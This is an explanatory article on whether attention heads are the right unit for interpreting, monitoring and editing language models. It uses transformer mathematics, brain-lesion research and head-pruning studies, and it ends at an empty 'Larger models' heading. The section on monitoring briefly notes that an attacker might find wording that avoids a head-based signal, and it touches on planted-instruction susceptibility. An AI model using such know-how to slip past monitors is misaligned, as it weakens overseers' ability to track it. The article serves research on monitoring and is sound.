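# Attention Heads as a Unit for Monitoring and Intervening on Language Models

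## What an attention head is and what a right unit would have to do

An attention head is one of the parallel parts of an attention layer in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. For each position in a text, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then moves information from those positions to the current one. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Since about 2019, researchers have looked for heads with recognizable functions, such as linking a verb to its object. Safety researchers now record, switch off or edit small sets of heads to track or change behaviour such as refusal of harmful requests, honesty, or susceptibility to instructions that an attacker has planted in a document.

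Work that monitors or intervenes on attention heads often assumes, without argument, that the head is the right unit. Researchers could instead use single neurons, whole layers, or directions in activation space that the architecture doesn't single out. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis is "doomed" if it makes wrong assumptions about a network's basic units. It proposes its own unit, a product of two vectors, one representing an item and the other the role that item fills. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) argue that every unit has advantages and drawbacks, and that the best one depends on the researcher's goal. Their view is the more useful starting point, because a head could fail to explain a model's behavior and still be useful for detecting problems.

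### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every possible next token. It first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the running example from here on, that list has 4,096 entries.

This vector is the start of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. The Llama model has 32 layers, each pairing an attention layer with an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron, which processes every position separately). Both compute a result from the stream's current contents and add it back in. Because they only add to the stream, a later part can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.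 After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores for the next token.

Only the attention layers move information from one position to another. Without them, the model could predict the next word only from the current one, so it could learn little more than word pairs, such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

When researchers say that a head "attends to" tokens, "reads from" the residual stream and "writes to" it, they are describing matrix products, though the verbs make these operations sound purposeful.

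### One head, step by step

Each attention layer in the Llama model has 32 heads, for a total of 1,024. A head consists of four matrices of learned numbers, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Each of the first three shrinks a stream vector from 4,096 numbers to 128, the head dimension, and W_O expands the result back to 4,096. Each head has about 2.1 million parameters, and together the heads hold roughly a third of the model's total.

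Write xᵢ for the stream vector at position i. The head then does the following:

1. It computes a query at the current position, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and a key and a value at every position j up to and including i: kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. It scores each of those positions by how well query and key line up: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √128. A mask rules out later positions, so the model cannot look ahead.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). The weights are positive and sum to one. Researchers call the full table of them the attention pattern.
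4. It averages the values with those weights, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, and adds W_O rᵢ to the stream at position i.

(Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which lets the score vary with distance. The rotation changes none of the arguments below.)

W_Q and W_K affect the result only through their product, and so do W_V and W_O. This is why Elhage and colleagues split a head into a QK circuit and an OV circuit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, says that the QK circuit determines where to attend and the OV circuit determines what information is moved. Each circuit is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with rank at most 128, so a head can read only a small part of the information in the residual stream.

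The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text has mentioned "Marie Kowalska" and later reaches "Marie" again. A head in an earlier layer has already added to the position of "Kowalska" a record that "Marie" came just before it. The induction head's query at the second "Marie" matches that record, so the head attends to "Kowalska", and its OV circuit raises the probability of "Kowalska" as the next word. This mechanism requires two heads in different layers, and Elhage and colleagues found it only in models with at least two attention layers.

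Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a looser version of the induction head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a rhyming poem, one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head matches on the word, but this head's QK circuit matches on the vowel sound. Its OV circuit copies the line break, as in any induction head.

Because the two circuits are separate, a strong attention weight is poor evidence of influence. A head can put nearly all its weight on a token and then write almost nothing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews 2019 experiments in which removing highly attended tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes badly degraded the prediction.

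The usual description of an attention layer does not treat its heads separately. It stacks the 32 vectors r into one vector of 4,096 numbers and multiplies that by one large output matrix, because a computer runs one large multiplication faster than 32 small ones. But cut the large matrix into 32 blocks of 128 columns, W¹ to W³², and the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication give

[W¹ W² … W³²] · [r¹; r²; …; r³²] = W¹r¹ + W²r² + … + W³²r³²

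where the superscripts number the heads. The layer's output is the plain sum of what each head would have produced alone. A researcher can therefore record one head's term, or delete it, and leave the other 31 terms exactly as they were. For Kadem and Zheng, this modularity is what makes systematic experiments on heads possible.

However, heads are independent only within a layer. Later layers take the whole sum as input, after a normalization step rescales it, so deleting one term changes what every later part computes. Elhage and colleagues developed their account on models with no MLPs and at most two layers, and they set normalization aside. Although the sum is exact in any transformer of this design, the model's answer is not necessarily a sum of separate contributions from its heads.

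### Why the boundary between heads is real

A sum can be split in many ways, so additivity alone would not make the head special. The 128 value coordinates inside a head, for instance, are arbitrary, because we can multiply W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse without changing the model's behavior. But the boundaries between heads are fixed, because each head applies its own softmax.

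Each head applies its own softmax, so QK computations do not transfer freely from head to head. If head A scores two tokens 2 and 0, and head B scores the same tokens 1 and 0, the softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.88 in A and 0.73 in B, a total of 1.61. Moving B's whole QK computation into A changes the scores to 3 and 0 in A and to 0 and 0 in B. The first token's weights become 0.95 and 0.50, a total of 1.45. The summed scores are unchanged, but the summed attention weights are different, which would change the output even if both heads copied identical information. For the same reason, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, had to standardize attention scores within each head before they could compare them across heads.

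A softmax also makes tokens compete, since more weight on one means less on the others. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement a rule like "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher than B. The rule would exist only inside that head's softmax. They don't yet know how often heads use such rules.

The boundary between heads can affect which mistakes a model makes. The effect of an OV circuit depends on the attended token, not on the position the attention comes from. So if a single head helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending back to "keep", it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models. Two heads, one for each phrase, could avoid the problem.

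*HydraHead* (2026), a proposal for mixing types of attention within a model, makes a different case for heads, based on the jobs they appear to do. Its evidence includes a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses to choose the right name at the end of a sentence. The softmax argument shows that a head is a real component of the model, but the architecture doesn't determine whether a head has only one job or whether other heads share that job, so both have to be tested empirically.

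### Where the boundary gives way

If two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern, they average over the same positions with the same weights, and their joint output depends only on the sum of their OV circuits. One head might carry the grammatical number of the previous word and the other its tense, or each might carry half of both. Later parts of the model would receive the same input either way, so the output, at least, would not lead training to favor separating the two features. Which head carries tense, if either does alone, may therefore be an accident of training.

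Two heads rarely have identical attention patterns, but the argument holds approximately when the patterns are similar. Moving a piece D of the OV circuit from one head to the other changes the output by D applied to the difference between the two heads' attention-weighted averages of the input. The more alike the patterns are, the less it matters how the OV circuit is split between the heads.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports something close to this in transformers trained on artificial sequences, which were driven by several independent hidden factors. The task constrained only the heads' combined contribution. Some heads specialized in one factor, some worked together on one, and some handled several, depending on the data, the number of heads available and the course of training. The setting is artificial, but it allows the heads to be compared with a known correct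 computation, which is not available for natural language models.

Several heads can compute similar patterns even though each has its own softmax. Bushnaq and colleagues found attention to recent tokens spread over most heads of one layer in a small language model. They suggest it may be spread this way because several heads together can read more from the residual stream than one head could.

Heads in different layers can merge in another way, when a later head passes on information that an earlier head has moved. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) shows that such a pair has a combined pattern (the product of the two patterns) and a combined OV circuit (the product of the two circuits). The pair behaves much like a single head, but one that isn't listed among the model's parts. The Llama model has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers. Elhage and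 colleagues found that these "virtual" heads mattered little in small two-layer models, so they may limit the usefulness of heads as a unit more in principle than in practice.

Many newer models also blur the boundary between heads by design, through grouped-query attention. A model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. To save memory, Llama 3 8B, a successor to the 7B model, has 32 sets of queries per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by four heads. Every head still has its own queries, softmax and block of the output matrix, so the outputs add up as before. But editing a key or value matrix now changes four heads at once. And if two heads in a group attend in the same way, together they can carry no more information than one head could, because both read the same 128-dimensional value vectors.

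### The tools, and two complications

Most of the evidence on heads comes from a few methods. One is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a head's output with something uninformative and measures what changes. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on another input. Testing every head of the Llama model once takes 1,024 rounds, and testing every pair would take over half a million.

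A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect some property, such as whether a statement is true. It can succeed on activations that don't affect the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues stress that units often correlate with a concept without causally affecting how the model uses it. Steering does involve cause and effect, because a researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes.

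Sparse autoencoders offer an alternative to the architecture's own parts. They are networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction means one thing. The directions are often easier to interpret than neurons, but the rewriting loses some information, and nobody knows beforehand what the correct dictionary would be.

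The hope for one meaning per direction is a response to polysemanticity, where one part of a network responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. But a head can write in up to 128 independent directions, so, as Luger and colleagues note, it can do several unrelated things and keep the results distinguishable without superposition.

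Attention superposition is the further hypothesis that one behaviour is spread over several heads, each of which also contributes to other behaviours. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, calls the simple units that might lie underneath "attention features". Early experiments in the paper suggest that where information moves is linked to what information moves, so a method should study the two together. If so, a good unit should include both a QK and an OV part, as a head does despite its other faults.

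### Four tests

The field has no agreed standard for a good unit. This reference applies four tests of its own, though some have precedents. For example, Kadem and Zheng describe an earlier scheme by Jacovi and Goldberg, under which an explanation is faithful if removing the parts it names does serious damage, removing the other parts does not, and the explanation stays the same for models that behave identically.

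A head should be specific, meaning that it does one thing, on ordinary text as well as on a study's prompts. Luger and colleagues warn that what a head does on one rarely matches what it does on the other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies a similar test to circuits, which are sets of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. Its results are mildly encouraging for heads, because MLP blocks made up most of what different tasks had in common, while heads appeared mainly in the parts that tasks did not share. But an MLP block contains all of a layer's neurons, while a head is a small part of an attention layer, so the difference may be partly due to size.

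A right unit would have to be complete, meaning that no other part of the model performs the same function. This is hard to check because if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, and both look unimportant until someone removes them together. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples had shaped one induction head and found that the same examples had shaped other induction heads too. It concludes that heads are "tractable handles" on a mechanism, which need not be located in any single head.

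The right unit would have to be stable, meaning that findings about it hold across inputs, training runs and architectures. A head's number has no meaning across training runs. Swapping two heads within a layer of the 7B model, along with their blocks of the output matrix, doesn't change what the model computes, so there is no reason to expect a second training run to put the same function in the same slot. At best, another model will have some head with the same role.

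The head has an advantage if it beats another unit at the same job. Many studies never make this comparison. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers mostly measure a new method against others that use the same kind of unit. The comparison should also consider how much computation it takes to search each kind of unit. The Llama model has 1,024 heads but about 352,000 MLP neurons, and its residual stream has infinitely many possible directions. A researcher can test every head in a morning.

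Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a stress test for claims about the roles of heads, gives an example in its title.

### Explaining, monitoring and intervening

The tests matter to different degrees for different purposes.

An explanation of how a model produces a behaviour must above all be specific and complete. If a head does three jobs, a label that names only one of them is wrong most of the time. An account that mentions only one of five heads doing the same job leaves out most of the mechanism.

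Monitoring requires much less of a head than intervention does. The head's signal must reliably correlate with the property of interest, but it need not cause anything. Copies of the signal elsewhere in the model are harmless, because the monitor only has to read one. The head's other functions matter only if they cause false alarms on the text the monitor will see. Stability is a bigger concern, since further training might move the signal and an attacker might find wording that avoids it. Another is whether the head improves on a probe of the residual stream, which has access to everything that all the heads up to that point have written there. To be worth using, a single head has to give a cleaner signal or take less compute.

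Intervening on a head works only if changing the head changes the model's behavior, but removal and steering have different requirements. Removing a head eliminates a function only if no other part of the model supplies it, and it also disrupts anything else the head does. Steering requires less, because adding a vector to a head's 128 averaged values has exactly the same effect as adding W_O times that vector to the residual stream. A researcher could push the model toward honesty through a head that previously had nothing to do with honesty. Successful steering through a head therefore does not show that the head already had that function. Mueller and colleagues cite a similar result for model editing, in which the places where researchers had located a fact were not the best places to change it.

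If five heads each carried the signal that a request is harmful, and each also helped keep verbs in agreement with their subjects, a monitor could work well by reading just one of them. Deleting that head would probably leave refusals unchanged, while deleting all five might stop the refusals but also damage the model's grammar.

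## What neuroscience learned about assigning functions to places

Physicians and physiologists have long inferred what parts of the brain do from what patients and animals lose after damage. This led to a dispute, now more than 150 years old, over localization, the claim that a particular place in a system carries out a particular function. Most of the errors the dispute exposed are just as easy to make with attention heads.

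### Lesions and places

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who seemed to understand speech but could say little besides the syllable "tan". After the patient died, Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe, and he came to believe that producing speech depends on that region.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley published experiments on rats in 1929 that led him to nearly the opposite view. He removed different amounts of cortex, the brain's outer layer, from different places and ran the rats through mazes. Their errors depended mostly on how much cortex he had removed and hardly at all on where. He called this mass action, and he also proposed equipotentiality, the idea that any intact part of a large area can do the work of the whole. Critics pointed out that a rat in a maze uses sight, touch, smell and movement together, so damage almost anywhere will worsen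 its performance. A language model's average accuracy on ordinary text has the same weakness as a test, because many parts of the model contribute to it.

Localization worked much better in studies of stroke patients. Some of these patients have chronic aphasia, a lasting loss of language after brain damage. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, cite statistical models that explain over 60% of the variation in its severity from the location of the damage alone. Studies of such patients also find separate regions for the sounds of words, their meanings, grammar and fluency. These results are stronger because the patients' brains had already had time to recover what they could. But each region contains millions of neurons, so the results support localization only at that scale.

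Fridriksson and colleagues then used the patients' data to interpret errors in a 13-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They disturbed individual layers of the model and gave it two language tests that the patients had taken. From the model's errors, they predicted where a person who made the same errors would have brain damage. In about two thirds of the conditions, the prediction matched the actual damage of patients with similar errors better than chance. The researchers caution that the model and the patients could make similar errors through different mechanisms. Because they disturbed whole layers, the study does not show what individual heads do.

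A single lesion and a single failed task prove little, since the failed task may simply be the harder one. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which two kinds of damage have opposite effects on two tasks. Suppose healthy people score 95% on both a speaking test and a comprehension test, and patients score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Speaking | Comprehension |
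|---|---|---|
| Damage to region A | 40% | 90% |
| Damage to region B | 90% | 40% |

The first row alone could mean that speaking is harder than comprehension, so any damage impairs it first. The second row rules that out, because damage to region B would then have impaired speaking more than comprehension. We can express the pattern as a difference between differences. Speaking minus comprehension is −50 points in the first row and +50 in the second, a gap of 100. If each lesion lowered both scores by the same amount, the gap would be zero.

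So the two abilities depend on at least partly different things. The table does not show what either region does. Region A might plan sentences, or it might only keep another region active while that region plans them.

### Damage with effects elsewhere

Neurologists call it diaschisis when a lesion in one part of the brain disturbs a healthy part connected to it. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), a review of how brain imaging developed, describes a patient with damage to the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain. An undamaged area of the patient's frontal cortex was underactive when the patient read but normally active when the patient named objects, so the lesion's effect on that area depended on the task.

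Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed how badly such effects can mislead an experimenter. They studied zebra finches, which learn a song and then repeat it with little variation. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC, which generates the song's timing. When the researchers silenced Nif in five birds with a drug, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the same dose just above Nif had no such effect. By the usual reasoning, these results would mean that Nif helps to produce the song.

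But when the researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the birds' songs were close to normal when they sang again two days later. They had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song through practice. To find out what had happened, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of the region, HVC's background activity immediately dropped sharply, and some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded. The song was reliably back by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing had returned to its old pattern by the third.

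Otchy and colleagues concluded that HVC can produce the song without any information from Nif, but needs a certain level of excitation. When HVC suddenly loses Nif's input, many of its neurons receive too little excitation to fire until they become more sensitive. In a computer simulation, this adjustment was enough to restore the song, though the team could not rule out other mechanisms. They found the same contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Briefly silencing motor cortex ruined the rats' performance, but rats that had permanently lost the area could still perform the skill five to ten days after the operation.

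The paper calls a region permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Temporarily silencing a region can't show which kind it is. Silencing Nif stops the song for an hour either way, but the distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know where the brain stores the song or to stop it for good.

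Later work complicates this account. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports no measured change in song when researchers used light to interfere with Nif's connections to HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time during singing, though the interference may have been too short to matter. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds whose songs stayed disrupted for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds eventually sang much as before, but some of the circuit's activity remained abnormal. So even a full return of the behaviour doesn't show that the original mechanism has returned.

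### Two structures for one job

The finches show that a region can look essential to a skill that survives without it. A region can also look useless when it contributes to a skill, if another region can do the same job. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, call this degeneracy and point out that both standard methods miss it. A scan of a healthy person may show all the interchangeable systems active at once, and a patient who has lost one of them may perform normally.

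Researchers once hoped to find the "necessary and sufficient" regions for each task. *Modules and brain mapping* explains that this failed because a task may have no necessary region if either of two regions can do it. The review describes three patients with damage to the left hemisphere, where one reading route runs through the parietal cortex and another through the putamen and insula. Two patients had damage to only one route and could still read. The third had damage to both and read poorly. Healthy people with more activity in the putamen during reading tended to have less in the parietal cortex, which fits the idea that people rely on the two routes to different degrees.

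A study could easily overlook this. Suppose strokes damage region A in a fraction *a* of patients and region B in a fraction *b*, independently. The share of patients with a deficit is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) if a task needs both regions, but only *ab* if either region is enough. With *a* = *b* = 0.2, these shares are 36% and 4%, and every patient in the 4% has damage to both regions.

Eye movements are a well-studied example. Stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes an animal's eyes jump to a new position. According to *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, permanent loss of one of these structures impairs eye movements only temporarily, while loss of both causes a lasting impairment.

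Compensation can also be much faster than the finches' two days. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what interpretability research can take from neuroscience, describes a 2016 experiment on mice that were waiting to make a movement. Silencing the planning area in one hemisphere disrupted its activity, but the activity recovered quickly afterwards. When the experimenters silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side could apparently restore the other, too quickly for relearning to be the cause.

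### The face area, and what can be read from it

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity, to find a patch on the underside of the brain that responded more to faces than to other objects. They named it the fusiform face area and argued that it is specialized for faces.

In 2001, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues challenged that view in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless patterns. They then split each person's scans in half and compared patterns of activity across the cortex that responds to objects. A comparison counted as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs in one half resembled the pattern for chairs in the other half more than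 it resembled the pattern for shoes. The comparisons were correct 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then left out all the cortex that responded most strongly to either of the two categories in a comparison, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Even using only the small patch that responded most to faces, they identified categories with 83% accuracy and did better than chance on every category except shoes.

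This result is encouraging for monitoring, because activity in a patch that prefers faces can show whether a person is looking at a house or a bottle. It is weaker evidence about function, because an analyst may be able to decode a pattern that the rest of the brain never uses. Haxby and colleagues also acknowledged that their results did not explain how brain damage can take away the ability to recognize faces in particular. Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, later trained a single artificial network on six categories of images and analysed it in the same way. The network reproduced both Haxby's findings and those of a 2002 study that had seemed to contradict them, so neither set of findings can settle which theory is right.

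Electrical stimulation is a more direct test. Researchers can pass small currents through electrodes that surgeons have placed in the brains of some people with epilepsy. In 2012 Parvizi and colleagues found that stimulating the face area distorted a patient's view of faces. Discover's *Facephenes* describes a later patient who saw phantom faces under stimulation and reported that the experimenter's face was turning into an anime character's. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports on stimulation at 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 of them selective for faces. Patients reported distorted faces only at some of those 24, and never when the researchers secretly left the current off. The team called this part of its work anecdotal because it could not run proper controls at a hospital bedside.

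The face area therefore has a causal role in seeing faces, which decoding alone could not have shown. Its exact role is less clear. In the one patient studied in *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity*, stimulating one face-selective region reduced face selectivity in distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere, so stimulation has remote effects just as silencing does. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes a continuing disagreement about whether the area handles faces specifically or expert recognition of any kind. Kanwisher's side was right that the patch matters for faces, but information about objects is also available far beyond the patch that prefers them, as Haxby's side argued.

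*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) found a similar spread of information at the level of single neurons. It analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of pictures and then either recognize it or reproduce it. Some neurons responded selectively to one variable, such as which kind of test the monkey was facing. But as Hu and colleagues note, such variables could still be decoded from the population when the analysis excluded those neurons.

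An example with two neurons shows how this is possible. Suppose the first neuron fires when the test is recall and the picture is A, or when the test is recognition and the picture is B. Over all trials it fires equally often for both tests. The second neuron fires whenever the picture is A, whatever the test. Neither neuron alone carries information about the test, but together they determine it. When the second neuron fires, the first fires only for recall, and when the second is silent, the first fires only for recognition. A researcher who labelled neurons one at a time would miss this, and the same could happen with heads.

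Rigotti and colleagues also found that this rich mixture of responses collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests the monkeys' brains use the mixture, although a correlation with errors is weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

### A chip with every wire known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether poor data was to blame for such disputes by studying a system for which they had all the data. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines, that includes all 3,510 transistors and every connection among them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

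They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others.

Some transistors in the microprocessor, when disabled, stopped exactly one game from starting. A researcher could therefore pair a "Donkey Kong transistor" with a "Space Invaders transistor" and find a perfect double dissociation. But no transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong. Each belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, and whether its loss matters depends on what a game needs while starting up.

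Recordings from the chip were misleading too. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they knew the ones they displayed were not directly connected with brightness. Analyzing all the transistors at once revealed real signals, including the chip's clock, but did little to explain how the chip processes information.

The chip can be explained in terms of units such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. Each contains many transistors, and the methods recovered little of that organization. Jonas and Kording think their lesion results would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation instead of starting whole games. Removing larger pieces might also have roughly separated some functions, though they doubt this would count as understanding.

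"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" warns against generalizing too freely from a chip to a brain. Engineers designed the chip, and it lacks much of a brain's redundancy. An attention head, with about two million parameters, is also far larger than a transistor. But a language model shares the properties that made the chip experiment possible, because researchers know all of its connections and can change any part of it. The methods failed on the chip even with no noise and no missing data, so perfect access to a language model doesn't guarantee that they will succeed there.

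### What carries over to language models

Hu and colleagues draw principles for interpretability research from this history. They say researchers should treat the unit of analysis as a hypothesis, and they list the attention head among the units that researchers tend to take for granted. Researchers should also distinguish information that a model only represents from information that its later computations use, and showing that a part matters from showing what it does. The other principles concern how the roles of different parts depend on one another, which findings hold across training runs and models, and how much a result depends on the method of measurement.

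The paper argues from existing studies and doesn't say how much evidence would settle any of these questions. Its most practical advice is to state the operation a component supposedly performs and derive predictions that could distinguish this account from its rivals. For example, if a head supposedly copies names, changing a name earlier in the prompt should change what the head writes. Deleting the head should make the model worse at repeating names but not at choosing verb endings.

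Language models are easier to study than brains in several ways. Their weights do not change while they run, so a model cannot change through practice between the damage and the test. But fixed weights also rule out the test that exposed the error about Nif. Otchy and colleagues waited two days and saw the song come back, whereas a model with a deleted head stays in its initial disturbed state unless someone trains it further.

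Replacing a head's output with its average over many texts is a partial substitute. It keeps the steady part of the head's contribution and removes the part that varies with the input. If deleting the head ruins a behaviour and supplying the average restores it, the head was probably permissive for that behaviour. A frozen model can still compensate for damage, much as the mouse's two hemispheres did, because later components can offset part of a deletion within the same forward pass. So in a language model, as in a finch, the effect of damaging a part does not establish the part's function, and the absence of an effect is poor evidence that the part does nothing.

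Being able to repeat an intervention exactly helps most with degeneracy. To study the loss of two regions together, neurologists have to find patients whose strokes damaged both, while a researcher can delete any pair of heads in a model and restore them afterwards. The number of combinations limits this approach, since a model with 1,024 heads has about 178 million possible sets of three. But repeating the same deletion on the same prompts gives the same result every time, so the repetitions provide no evidence about how the head behaves on other text.

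The damage from a deletion also needs a baseline. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) divided image-recognition networks into clusters of related neurons and compared the damage from deleting each cluster with the damage from deleting 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. If only the amount of tissue mattered, as in Lashley's mass action, deleting a cluster would do no more harm than deleting a random group. A disproportionate number of clusters were unusually important, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. A study that deletes ten "refusal heads" should likewise compare the damage with that from deleting ten other heads.

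Knowing a transformer's complete wiring removes some of the doubts neuroscientists face. Otchy and colleagues needed extra injections to show that their drug had not leaked into HVC, while someone who edits a head knows exactly which numbers changed. But the gap between what can be decoded and what is used is, if anything, wider in a transformer. Components only add to the residual stream, so a property can remain readable many layers after the last component that used it. This suits monitoring very well. For explanation or intervention, researchers still have to change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In experiments on attention heads, it sometimes doesn't.

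The brain's face area sits in roughly the same place in most people, so what doctors learn from one group of patients helps with the next. Attention heads have no such shared anatomy across training runs, but two models may still share a procedure. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply a neuroscientist's distinction between levels of analysis to AI, use the example of a cash register, which can add numbers with gears or with silicon. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuits in language models can keep roughly the same algorithm across training and model size while the components that implement it change.

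## How many heads a model can lose

Engineers prune attention heads, permanently removing many of them, to make models smaller and faster. Pruning is also a rough test of whether every head does a separate job that the model needs, since removing any such head would make the model worse. Since 2019 researchers have repeatedly found that models can lose many heads with little effect on their test scores. But a head can be dispensable for several reasons, and test scores can't distinguish between them.

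### One head at a time, then many

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied a model that translates English into French. An encoder processes the English sentence and a decoder generates the French one. The model has three types of attention: among the English words, among the French words generated so far, and from the French words to the English ones. Each type has six layers of 16 heads. They replaced one head's output with zeros and measured the change in BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human ones. The full model scored 36.05.

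Only eight of the 96 heads that connect English words to each other changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed alone, and in four of those eight cases the score improved. The largest loss from removing any one head was 0.53 points.

The researchers then removed all but one head from a layer of the translation model, and for most layers the best single head was enough. The exception was the attention from French to English, where reducing the last layer to one head lowered the score by 13.56 points. When the researchers chose the remaining head on one dataset and tested it on another, half of the translation model's layers showed a significant loss. In BERT, a Google model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the best single head was enough for every layer on a test of whether one sentence implies another.

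To remove heads from the whole model at once, Michel and colleagues needed a ranking. They multiplied each head's output by a gate ξₕ, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is gone, and defined the head's importance as

Iₕ = E |∂L/∂ξₕ| = E |Attₕ · ∂L/∂Attₕ|

where L is the model's prediction error on an input, Attₕ is the head's output, and E is an average over inputs. The score measures how quickly the error changes as the gate begins to close. The absolute value prevents inputs where the head helps from cancelling inputs where it does harm. One forward and one backward pass over the data gives the scores of all the heads, so nobody has to test them separately.

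The researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads first and could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably fell. Removing heads one at a time had suggested that far more were unnecessary, but many of those heads were necessary as a group. Of the 96 heads connecting English words, 88 made no significant difference when removed alone, yet keeping only a fifth of the 96 lowered BLEU to around 30.

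### The heads that survive

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to remove. They added gates to the 48 encoder heads of an English-to-Russian model and trained it further on

total loss = translation loss + λ Σₕ P(gate h is open)

so that every open gate carried a cost, set by λ. Nearly all the gates ended up fully open or fully closed. On a standard translation dataset, the model lost 38 of its 48 encoder heads at a cost of 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, it lost 44 at a cost of 0.25.

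The researchers had already identified what some heads did. Some attended to the adjacent word, some followed grammatical relations such as the one between a verb and its subject, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. When 17 heads remained, all of these roles were still present. This is good evidence for the head as a unit of explanation, since the interpretable heads were also the last to be removed.

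However, as the number of heads shrank, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The heads could change roles because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, which Michel's team did not do. Voita's result shows that a model can learn to translate with ten encoder heads, but the other 38 may have been useful before the retraining. Models trained from scratch with the same small numbers of heads scored up to half a point lower than the pruned ones, so spare heads may also help a model learn.

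### Larger models

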